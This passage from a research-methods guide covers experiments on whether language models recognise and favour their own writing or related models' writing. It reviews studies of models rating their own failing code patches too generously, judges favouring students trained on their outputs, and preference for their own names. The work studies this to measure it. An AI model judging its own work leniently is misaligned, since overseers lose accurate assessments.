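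G. and Lindsey suggest that separate mechanisms could explain why perplexity predicted judges' preferences in Wataoka and colleagues' study but hardly predicted claims of authorship in Ackerman and Panickssery's. That explanation goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because a recognition test in a new session gives the model no stored request to compare the text with, and G.'s low-entropy vector still changed the model's claims of authorship in that setting. Explicit recognition may itself involve more than one mechanism, depending on the question and what is in the context.

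### The same mistake in two turns

Position can change a model's behaviour even when the model didn't write the text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors, such as "The answer is 3" after a request to add one and one, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

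A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time in the user's version and 28% of the time in the assistant's version has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%.

The experimenter planted the errors, so this result does not show models defending their own work. Tsui also points out that the two versions differ in more than the role, because the model continues a reply in one and starts a new reply in the other. Tsui therefore limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, although it did not change the apparent author. A good explanation is that the models had little training in correcting themselves mid-reply, especially as Tsui found that typical post-training examples for non-reasoning models contain no such corrections.

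Moving errors to the user's turn helped much less when the models had really made those errors and left them uncorrected. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them there, and may have lacked the knowledge to notice many of the rest.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, also studies text that is the model's own only because it appears in the model's turn. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question and measured how this changed its answer to another. In one small Qwen model, the inserted answer shifted the next answer in the same direction in 12% of question pairs under a survey-taker's system prompt and 81% under an assistant's. The effect of position therefore depends on the system prompt, so experimenters should keep that prompt fixed when moving a text between turns.

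### Judging code the model has just written

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design to vary both a text's origin and how it was presented. In one task, models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, then rated how correct the patches were. The benchmark's tests established which patches worked.

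The evaluator saw each patch in one of three formats. In the baseline format, the patch appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the same-turn format, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC here is the probability that a random working patch receives a higher rating than a random failing one.

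| Presentation | AUROC on the model's own patches |
|---|---|
| Baseline, user's turn | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 |

At baseline, the model separated passing patches from failing ones almost perfectly, so it was generally able to recognize its mistakes. It rated its own patches higher when they appeared in the assistant's turn, and the increase was largest for the failing patches.

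When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format. This result is hard to compare with the on-policy results because, according to the caption of the paper's figure, GPT-5 was the evaluator for those, so both the evaluator and its relation to the text changed (though the main text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator throughout). Better evidence comes from a matrix in which each model rated patches by every model. The increase from baseline to the previous-turn format was concentrated where evaluator and generator were the same, an interaction that a crossed design can detect.

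Explicit statements of authorship had little effect. When the patch was in the user's turn, a model's average rating usually differed by no more than about 0.5 points out of 10 between prompts that attributed the patch to that model, prompts that attributed it to another model, and prompts that named no author. Khullar and colleagues tested this wording on ratings of how risky a patch was, so the result may not carry over exactly to ratings of correctness. The same-turn prompt also used the phrase "your patch", so it combined an authorship label with origin and position. The previous-turn prompt used only the phrase "the above patch", so its result is easier to interpret.

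### What a label can do

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that authorship labels affect how models score text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Every model chose from the same sentences, so none could recognise its own selection by its prose style. The researchers labelled each selection "your own selection" or "another language model", and each label was true half the time.

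Judges scored selections an average of 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another's. Whether the label was true made almost no difference to this effect (the interaction between label and actual source was −0.01). Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of the ten judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another's. An experiment therefore needs an unlabelled condition to tell whether a judge is favouring its own text or penalising text by others.

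The actual source also had almost no effect (0.02 points), partly because Chae and colleagues had paired own and other selections that the same judge scored about equally without labels. This pairing removes most of any existing preference for the judge's own selections, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the effect of origin, though it is strong evidence about the effect of labels.

The disagreement with Khullar and colleagues is smaller than it sounds. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, and 0.5 points is 5% of the range on a 0-to-10 scale. One group calls an effect of this size a bias, while the other calls it negligible beside the effect of position. The effect also depends on the task. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment on research proposals, the self-label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility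 scores by about 0.1.

A label can also remove an effect. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when it could see it. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. With this label, the model changed its mind in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference.

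### Preferring one's own name

Some experiments on self-preference contain no text by the model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good words, such as "love" and "peace", and bad words, such as "hate" and "war". Each model had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each word. The score is the share of words for which the choice favoured the model's own name, so 0.5 means no preference.

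| GPT-4o's situation | GPT over Gemini | GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Developer access, no system prompt | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| System prompt says it is ChatGPT | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| System prompt says it is the rival | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The preferences in the website results are very large, and Gemini's and Claude's were similar (0.87 to 0.97). GPT-4o's preference disappeared without a system prompt, returned when the prompt gave its name, and reversed almost completely when the prompt gave a rival's name. The reversal was less consistent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no significant preference between the two names when the prompt called it ChatGPT.

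When Lehr and colleagues told models "You are not ChatGPT", the models did not show the same preference for GPT, so seeing the name was not enough to produce it. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, which the models could not have read about in training. Adding an instruction to be neutral hardly changed the results, which the researchers take as evidence against role-playing. That control isn't decisive, because a model could keep playing ChatGPT and ignore a general request to be fair.

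A model's preference for a name is weak evidence about which texts it prefers. A system prompt that calls GPT-4o "Gemini" doesn't change its weights, and its summaries would probably still read much like the ones it writes as GPT-4o. It might favour both Gemini's name and its own summaries. An experimenter could test this by independently varying the name in the system prompt and the source of unlabelled texts. If the model prefers the same texts when the name changes, its preference depends on the texts rather than the name.

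Labels that name a model also invoke its reputation. Chae and colleagues describe a study by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. This made Claude appear to favour itself and Gemini appear to disparage itself, although both may have been responding to the same reputations.

An experiment on unlabelled text has the opposite limitation. Lehr and colleagues note that a model may write in a certain style because it regards that style as good. It would then prefer its own text for the style, whether or not it connected the text with itself.

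### Choose the presentation for the claim

| Claim | How to present the text | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises its writing from the text alone | New session, user's turn, no labels or model names | Own text with other text |
| Standing in the assistant's turn changes its judgment | Each text in both turns, after the same request | The change for own text with the change for other text |
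| Being told it is the author changes its judgment | User's turn, with a true label, a false label and none | The same text under each label |
| It prefers its own name | Names alone, with no text by any model | True name, false name and no name in the system prompt |
| It is too lenient when reviewing its own work | The format the working system uses, with newly generated text | The same text in the user's turn of a new session |

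For most experiments on self-recognition, the first row is the right choice, because putting a text in the assistant's turn suggests who wrote it. Using the assistant's turn is right when studying a system in which a model reviews its own earlier replies, and testing such a system with fixed texts by other authors would underestimate the bias. Many commercial services don't let experimenters write the assistant's turn, but experimenters can still have the model generate the text in the conversation and then ask about it.

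### How a formatting leak shows in the data

If the format reveals the author, the evaluator's answers will follow the format when the experimenter changes it. Suppose a model has these claim rates, again invented:

| | Assistant's turn | User's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Own text | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Another model's text | 0.93 | 0.08 |

An experiment that put the model's own text in the assistant's turn and the other text in the user's turn would report 93.5% accuracy at recognising the model's writing. Accuracy is 51% when both texts are in the same turn, and 8.5% when the model's text is in the user's turn and the other text is in the assistant's. A model that recognised its own writing would stay well above 50% in all three cases.

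Smaller leaks have similar effects. The software may add a space, a line break or an end marker to only one source's texts, or a length limit may cut off only the rival's. Accuracy that is already near 100% on the first few words and doesn't rise with longer texts suggests such a cue, because evidence from style should accumulate. Accuracy should then fall sharply once the formats are identical. A fall after trimming texts to equal length is harder to interpret. Ackerman and Panickssery treat their untrimmed results as an example of a surface cue, but they also expected genuine self-recognition to be hard between chat models, because similar post-training makes those models write alike.

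The most direct check compares two texts that the evaluator wrote for the same prompt. The experimenter runs one through the software that prepares the evaluator's own texts and the other through the software that prepares the rival's. The evaluator should pick each half the time. If it picks the one prepared as its own in 80% of pairs, the preparation is revealing which text the experimenter counts as the evaluator's.

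## Decide whether related models count as self

Suppose an evaluator labels as its own most of the texts written by a smaller model from the same company. Those labels are correct if related models count as self and wrong if they don't. Experimenters often don't state this choice, so two studies can score the same behaviour in opposite ways.

### What relatives have in common

| Relative | Weights it shares with the evaluator | Training data it shares | Style |
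|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | The same weights at lower precision | All | Almost identical |
| Fine-tuned descendant | The evaluator's weights, then altered | All, plus some of its own | Close at first, less so with more training |
| Earlier or later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) | An earlier or later state of the same weights | Most | Close within a stage of training, often different across stages |
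| Base model | The weights before post-training | The pretraining text only | Nearer to web text than to an assistant's replies |
| Another size in the family | Usually none | Most | Similar |
| Student trained on the evaluator's outputs | None, unless it began from the same base model | The evaluator's own writing | An imitation of the evaluator's |

Related models often have similar weights, training data and style, but any one of these can differ while the others stay much the same. Developers usually train each size of a model separately, so two sizes can have a similar style but no weights in common. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, but post-training gives it a different style.

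Student models are the clearest case of shared style without shared descent, because they learn from a teacher model but have none of its weights. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained a small classifier to tell apart answers by students of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. It was 82.4% accurate, where guessing would give 33%, so the students had picked up something distinctive from their teachers.

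Product names are a poor guide to how closely two models are related, because a company may build a new version from the old one's weights or train it from scratch, and it rarely says which.

### How different relatives look from outside

How accurately any evaluator can tell related models apart is limited by how much their writing differs. In their 2025 paper *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues trained separate classifiers to name the model that wrote a text. The classifiers were 97.1% accurate across five chat systems from different companies (chance is 20%), but 59.8% accurate across four sizes of Qwen-2.5 (chance is 25%).

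The sizes are therefore much harder to tell apart than the companies, though far from identical. A better classifier might score higher, so these figures do not give the ceiling. They still show that an evaluator with 55% accuracy against its sibling and 90% against an unrelated model may be using the same skill in both tests.

### Judges and the students they taught

Li and colleagues tested whether a judge favours models that learned from its text. They gave 30,000 prompts to each of three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B). They then fine-tuned pretrained copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each teacher's answers, producing three student models per starting model. They used pretrained versions because a chat version might already have learned from another model's outputs.

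The students answered 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks on which a judge compares two answers at a time. The teachers served as the judges. For teachers i and j, the preference leakage score is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

where WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to i's student, and AVG(i, j) is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge's student 40%. Each student's average is then 50%, its own teacher is 20% more generous than that, and the score is 20%.

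With Mistral students, the score averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, which would mean that each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins if the two judges were equally partial. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen students, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%, in the same order.

A score near zero means only that the two judges agree. It doesn't rule out bias, because they would also agree if both favoured GPT-4o's student equally. A high score is ambiguous too, because the formula doesn't include human votes. GPT-4o might write concisely and prefer concise answers, while Gemini might write at length and prefer detail. Each would then favour its own student for qualities that some readers also like.

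Li and colleagues define three ways the judge and the teacher can be related. They can be the same model, one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or they can belong to the same model family. The judge always evaluates text from a student, so even the "same model" condition tests how it evaluates a related model's text rather than its own.

| Relation of judge to teacher | What Li and colleagues did | Average score |
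|---|---|---|
| Same model | The judge taught the student | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | The judge's student taught a new student, on the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance | The same, on different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro judged those students | 2.8% |

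The inheritance result is striking because the preference hardly weakened over a second generation of students. The family results are harder to interpret because GPT-3.5-turbo is a weaker judge than GPT-4o, and a judge that often chooses almost at random will score low whatever its preferences. The table also comes from one starting model and one pair of teachers, with no margins of error, so the difference between 19.3% and 22.3% means little.

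In a second version of the experiment, Li and colleagues trained the students first on human-written answers and then on the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, and the score fell to 5.2%. Learning a teacher's preferences produced much less favouritism than imitating its text, which suggests that the judges were responding mainly to style. The score also rose with the proportion of the teacher's text in the training mix, with no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

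The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers. When they saw one answer at a time, their accuracy was 41.0% for GPT-4o, 53.2% for Gemini and 41.8% for Llama. When they saw pairs, it was 52.0%, 44.2% and 29.8%. Li and colleagues describe this as about the level of guessing, although 29.8% is well below 50% and suggests that Llama could tell the answers apart but usually picked the wrong one. A judge can favour a relative's text without recognising its source, so finding no recognition of relatives does not rule out a preference for them.

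### Separate terms for self and family

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured preference for a judge's own text separately from preference for its relatives' text, and used human ratings to account for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The same nine models then judged the answers. Their regression is

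judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The variable "family" is 1 only if another model in the judge's family wrote it. Each judge has a separate leniency δ, sensitivity β to the human score and self-bias γ. Each family has one coefficient λ, and η adjusts for the quality being rated.

| Family | Judges | Self-bias (γ) | Family bias (λ) |
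|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | Positive for both | Positive |
| Claude | Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Positive for 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for the others | Positive |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | Clearly negative for 8B | None found |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, Mistral Large | None or small | None found |

Llama 3 8B gave its own answers especially low scores for faithfulness, though human ratings of faithfulness differed little between models. The biases were small, at around 0.02 for the stronger judges. But nearly all average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and a gap of 0.02 was enough to separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-4o.

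The two older Claude models hardly favoured their own answers, yet they belong to a family whose members favoured one another, so the terms need to be separate. The GPT estimate is less reliable than the Claude one because it depends on only two combinations (GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4o and the reverse), while the Claude estimate depends on six.

The results changed little when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length or replaced the human ratings with ratings by models from other families. But human ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, and the annotators' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If judges and annotators value different styles, that difference can appear as bias in the regression.

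Leaving out the family term changes the estimate of self-bias. Suppose a judge adds 0.04 to its own score and 0.03 to the scores of two relatives, and scores six unrelated models without bias. Its self-bias is 0.04 compared with the unrelated models, 0.01 compared with its relatives, and 0.0325 compared with all eight together. Each figure is correct for its own comparison, but the last depends on how many relatives the experiment includes.

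### Family preference in other judging tasks

Models that describe images show a similar pattern across companies. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. They adjusted the scores for how high each judge's scores tended to be and for how highly the judges overall rated each model's captions.

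Four of the models are built on Qwen language models, though not all by Qwen's developer. Of the 12 scores they gave one another, nine were higher than expected. Across all possible groups of four models, only one count was higher. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. Koyama and colleagues attribute this to reused parts and training data, which is plausible but untested. They also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have different developers and no published common ancestry.

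Preference for relatives can also reverse between tasks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) excludes each judge's own answers and reports a ratio that is above 1 when the judge gives its relatives too much credit. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the ratio was 1.20 for two Llama 4 judges and 11.91 for GPT-5. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the ratios for the same Llama judges were 0.78 and 0.72, so they were comparatively hard on their relatives.

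Many experiments mix self and family in one figure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, two from each family, answered medical questions and ranked all the answers. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than other judges did, and placed their family's two answers 1.27 positions closer than judges from other families did. The researchers say they cannot separate the two effects, because the family figure includes each judge's own answers. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, averaging these with answers from the other model in the family would have roughly halved the family figure, to about 0.6. The other model therefore seems to have benefited almost as much as the judge itself.

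A judge that favours a related model may be reflecting a real disagreement about quality. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged nine models for *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, it ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second, while the two other judges ranked Luna fourth. The design could not show whether Sol was responding to a family style or to a merit that the others missed. The researchers call Luna's combined ranking the least trustworthy number in their results.

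Apparent favouritism can also have other explanations. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on supporting people in crisis, with three of them as judges. Llama 4 Maverick scored all the models generously, including itself, and once the researchers removed that leniency, its rating of itself was slightly lower than expected. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of child safety, gave Claude Opus 4.6 70% of the weight in its judging panel, and two Claude models had the lowest failure rates. The judge may have favoured related models, or the Claude models may simply have given safer answers. The researchers chose the weights to match human judgments, and the panel agreed with parents about as closely as parents agreed with one another.

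There is good evidence that some judges favour text from related models, but the size and even the direction of this effect depend on the judge and the task. Experimenters therefore cannot reuse a correction from another study and have to measure the effect on the texts they are using.

### Naming the exact version

Recognition experiments can hide family effects if they accept only one model version as correct. *Know Thyself?* used ten models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, at a temperature of 0.7. Every model then judged every text in both 1,000-text collections.

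When the researchers asked the models to pick a text's author from the list of ten, accuracy was 10.9% on the short texts and 10.3% on the long ones. Only five models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four did so for a long one. The models named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their answers for short texts and 97.7% for long ones, though these two families had written only 40% of the texts.

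For a yes-or-no question about authorship, the researchers set the threshold at 90% accuracy, because a model that always answers "no" is right about the texts by the nine other authors. Average accuracy was 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones, which they interpret as a failure of self-recognition. But this measure penalises a model for answering "yes". A model that claims 30% of its own texts and 12% of the others has an accuracy of 82.2%, below the threshold, even though it claims its own texts two and a half times as often. If its own texts and the others are weighted equally, its accuracy is 59%. The published averages do not show how many of the ten models are like this, but scoring below 90% is not by itself evidence that a model cannot recognise its own text.

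The list of ten also contains three GPT models. If GPT-4.1-mini attributes its own text to GPT-4.1, exact scoring counts the answer as just as wrong as "Grok". Some models may not even be able to identify their own version. In one explanation, GPT-5 rejected the GPT-5 option on the grounds that no such model existed yet, although the researchers found that models could generally identify their own family.

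Accepting any family member as correct would fix one problem and create another. An evaluator that answers "GPT-4.1" to everything would be right about all the GPT texts without having recognised any of them. The experimenter needs to know how often it names its family for relatives' text and how often it does so for everyone else's. The following claim rates are invented:

| | Own text | Sibling's text | Unrelated model's text | Accuracy against sibling | Accuracy against unrelated model |
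|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 51% | 80% |
| Evaluator B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 77.5% | 80% |

If evaluator A recognises only the style of its model family and evaluator B recognises its own version's text, a test against only unrelated models will not distinguish them. Desai and colleagues' test could not have distinguished them either, because it counted naming the right company as correct. Testing only against sibling models would make evaluator A seem to have no self-recognition at all.

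### Base models and checkpoints

A chat model and its base model are the most closely related models that differ strongly in training. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claimed its base model's summaries about as confidently as its own, but claimed almost none of the human summaries. G. suggests that the model recognises the base model's summaries as something it could have produced.

Shared ancestry may explain why the Llama chat model labels the base model's summaries as its own. But a one-sentence summary of a given article leaves little room for style, so the chat model might label any competent machine-written summary that way. Testing it on summaries by the base version of Qwen or Gemma would help. If it labels those as its own just as often, ancestry doesn't explain the result.

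The chat model also confidently claimed summaries in a condition labelled "instruct-off-policy", which G. never defines. The label could mean text from the same chat model under a different prompt, in which case the claims would be correct by the same-weights definition. It could also mean text from other companies' chat models, in which case they would be errors. The second reading is less likely because G. reports elsewhere that this model can distinguish its text from other models' text, but the condition shouldn't count as evidence about related models until its contents are known.

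Recognition between related models may work in only one direction. Ackerman and Panickssery's base model could not recognise text by its chat version, while G.'s chat model labelled text by its base version as its own. The two studies used different sizes of Llama, so their results are not directly comparable, but an experimenter should test both directions before treating two models as the same author.

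Checkpoints allow a finer comparison because they capture one model at successive stages of training. In the OLMo-3 experiment described earlier, G. and Lindsey found no entropy gap between own and other text in the base model. The gap appeared and grew over supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning with checkable answers (RLVR).

Each checkpoint read its own text and text by five models from other families, but never another checkpoint's text. The results therefore show when OLMo starts to treat its current text differently from other families' text, but not whether the RLVR version would treat the SFT version's text as its own. The gap may also grow partly because the texts changed, since post-training makes a model's writing more predictable and each later checkpoint read newer text.

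An experimenter could measure each of the four checkpoints' entropy on text from all four, which gives 16 combinations. If each checkpoint has its lowest entropy on its own text, the effect is specific to a stage of training. If the three post-trained checkpoints have similar entropy on one another's text and higher entropy on text from outside the lineage, the effect extends across the lineage. If every checkpoint has its lowest entropy on RLVR text, that text is easier to predict.

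### Training turns an evaluator into a relative

Fine-tuning an evaluator creates this problem. Even one update changes its weights, so the text it generated earlier came from a related model. Panickssery and colleagues and St. Amand and colleagues both trained evaluators to recognise text and then tested them on text generated before the training.

The difference would not matter if training left the model's writing unchanged, but Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that even brief training can change it. Generating new text after training does not solve the problem by itself, because both the text and the evaluator have then changed, and either change could explain a higher score.

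The solution is to have the evaluator from before training and the evaluator from after training judge both sets of text, along with a rival's. These claim rates are again invented:

| | Text from before training | Text from after training | Rival's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator before training | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Evaluator after training | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

This evaluator learned to label its predecessor's text as its own, but only partly extended that label to the text it writes now. An experiment that used only the old text would show excellent self-recognition. If the trained evaluator also labeled 92% of the new text as its own, either the training carried over or the new text was almost the same as the old. A test of whether two sources match, such as the one by Gao and colleagues, can help distinguish between these explanations. If the test finds no difference on the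 experiment's own prompts, the old text is an acceptable substitute for the new text in a test of style.

Developers face the same issue when they use an older version of a model to grade a newer one. LLaVA-1.5's preference for its successors suggests that the older version may be biased toward the newer one. If the newer version also learned from the older version's answers, Li and colleagues' results give reason to expect a larger bias.

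### Self, other or a separate category

| Claim | How to treat relatives | Comparison texts |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator recognises its family's style | As self | Unrelated models |
| The evaluator recognises its exact version | As other | Siblings and neighbouring checkpoints |
| A judge favours its own text in particular | As a separate category | Relatives and unrelated models, with an estimate for each |
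| A judge is neutral enough to rank competing models | As self | Unrelated models |
| A model would treat copies or successors as itself | As a separate category for each kind of relative | Unrelated models with a similar style |

A test of version recognition is hard to pass, so a null result is weak evidence unless a classifier can tell the sibling models apart on the same texts. On a leaderboard, a judge's bias distorts the ranking whether it favors the judge's own answers or a sibling's, so the safest course is to use judges from families that are not competing.

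A claim about family preference alone is easiest to test if judges never see their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this design, so any favouritism it measures towards a judge's family must be towards related models. The researchers also record the probability the judge assigns to each answer, to see how much of the family effect familiarity can explain.

Claims about copies need the most categories, because a quantised copy, a successor and a student are related to the evaluator in different ways. A model that treats its quantised copy and its student as itself, but not its base model, is probably responding to style. If it treats its base model as itself but not its student, even though the student's style is closer to its own, that is much better evidence that descent matters.

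All these rules depend on knowing which models are related, and companies rarely publish their training data. A supposedly unrelated model may have been trained on the evaluator's outputs, which would raise the scores the evaluator gives it and make the evaluator's self-preference look smaller. Using several comparison models from different developers reduces this problem, since a hidden relative's scores would stand out from the rest. The experimenter should sort the models into self, relatives and others before looking at the scores, because reclassifying a high-scoring model as a relative afterwards can make almost any pattern look like family preference.

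## Choose the comparison texts and test for an own-model effect

After sorting the models into self, relatives and others, the experimenter has to decide which of their texts to set against the evaluator's own. This choice can change the result completely. Suppose an evaluator claims 85% of its own texts and the following invented shares of other texts:

| Comparison text | Claim rate | Accuracy | What the accuracy shows |
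|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.15 | 85% | The evaluator separates machine writing from human writing |
| Model from another family | 0.50 | 67.5% | It responds to a style that the other family lacks |
| Sibling model | 0.80 | 52.5% | It can hardly tell its own version from a relative |
| Resample | 0.85 | 50% | The procedure has no obvious leak |

The evaluator treats its own text the same way in every row, but a researcher would report strong self-recognition from the first comparison alone and almost none from the third alone.

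Human text is the easiest comparison to pass, because an evaluator that labels all fluent machine prose as its own will do well. Text from another model family rules out that strategy but introduces differences in quality, length and formatting. If only one other model is used, the evaluator may simply have learned to reject that model's odd habits. Text from a model in the same family tests for something narrower than family style. A second sample from the evaluator itself only reveals leaks in the procedure, whether the question is about quality or authorship.

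### Model text against human text

Preference experiments have the same problem. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models acting as shopping or research assistants favour items described by another model. They used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B) wrote competing descriptions, and the same five then chose between the human and model versions, shown in both orders.

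The models usually chose the item with the model-written description. To check whether those descriptions were simply better, Laurito and colleagues showed the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions to 13 research assistants, who did not know which texts came from a model. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's text:

| Items | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
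| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% |

With GPT-3.5's text, the gap was smaller for products (29% against 66%) and papers (49% against 60%), and there was no gap for films. Only six human assistants judged each collection, so the human figures are rough, but the gap for products is far too large to be explained by the small number of judges.

These percentages average over all the evaluators, so they show a preference for machine writing in general. If GPT-4 chooses its own product descriptions 90% of the time, the cause might be a preference for its own text or a preference for GPT-4's writing that the other models share. Distinguishing the two requires every model to judge every model's text.

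### The generator-by-evaluator matrix

The results of such an experiment form a matrix with one row per generator and one column per evaluator. Let yᵢⱼ be the share of trials in which evaluator j chose generator i's text over the human one. The standard model is

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + errorᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the general appeal of generator i's text, and bⱼ is evaluator j's general readiness to choose model text. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise. γ is the own-model premium, the extra preference a model shows for its own text after accounting for aᵢ and bⱼ.

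No special software is needed to estimate γ from a complete matrix. With k models, each generator supplies one of the k diagonal cells and k − 1 of the k(k − 1) other cells, and so does each evaluator. The average of the aᵢ is therefore the same on and off the diagonal, and so is the average of the bⱼ. Both cancel in the subtraction:

γ = mean of the diagonal cells − mean of the other cells

This invented matrix shows why the subtraction has to use the whole table:

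| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text by A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Text by B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Text by C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The own-model effect, γ, is zero here because the diagonal cells, where each evaluator judges its own text, have the same average as the other cells, 0.70. All three evaluators also rank the texts in the same order. Evaluator A's choices alone could suggest self-preference, since it chooses its own text far more often than B's or C's, while evaluator C appears to favor the other texts over its own. If every diagonal cell were 0.06 higher, γ would be 0.06.

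The same matrix works for self-recognition if the cells contain claim rates. Then aᵢ is how often evaluators in general claim generator i's text, and bⱼ is how often evaluator j claims text from any generator. If some cells are missing, the simple subtraction no longer removes both effects, so the experimenter must fit the full model by regression.

### A shared taste in product descriptions

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the three matrices from the counts that Laurito and colleagues had published and estimated the premium in each:

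| Texts | Own-model cells | Other cells | Premium γ | p | Smallest detectable premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 | 0.046 |
| Film summaries | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 | 0.085 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | 0.14 | 0.034 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. If it makes no difference whether the evaluator and generator are the same model, shuffling the evaluators' names should give premiums about as large as the real one. For the three matrices together, 17 of the 120 possible arrangements of the five names gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.14.

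The last column is the smallest premium that this test would detect in 80% of repetitions. For the combined data, that is 3.4 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a smaller premium. Żatuchin puts the upper limit on the premium at about 4 points. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time and people chose them 36% of the time, a gap of 41 to 59 points. In this experiment, any preference a model had for its own text was at most about a tenth of the preference for model text in general.

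Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the result is relevant to its business. The counts are public, so others can check the calculation. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

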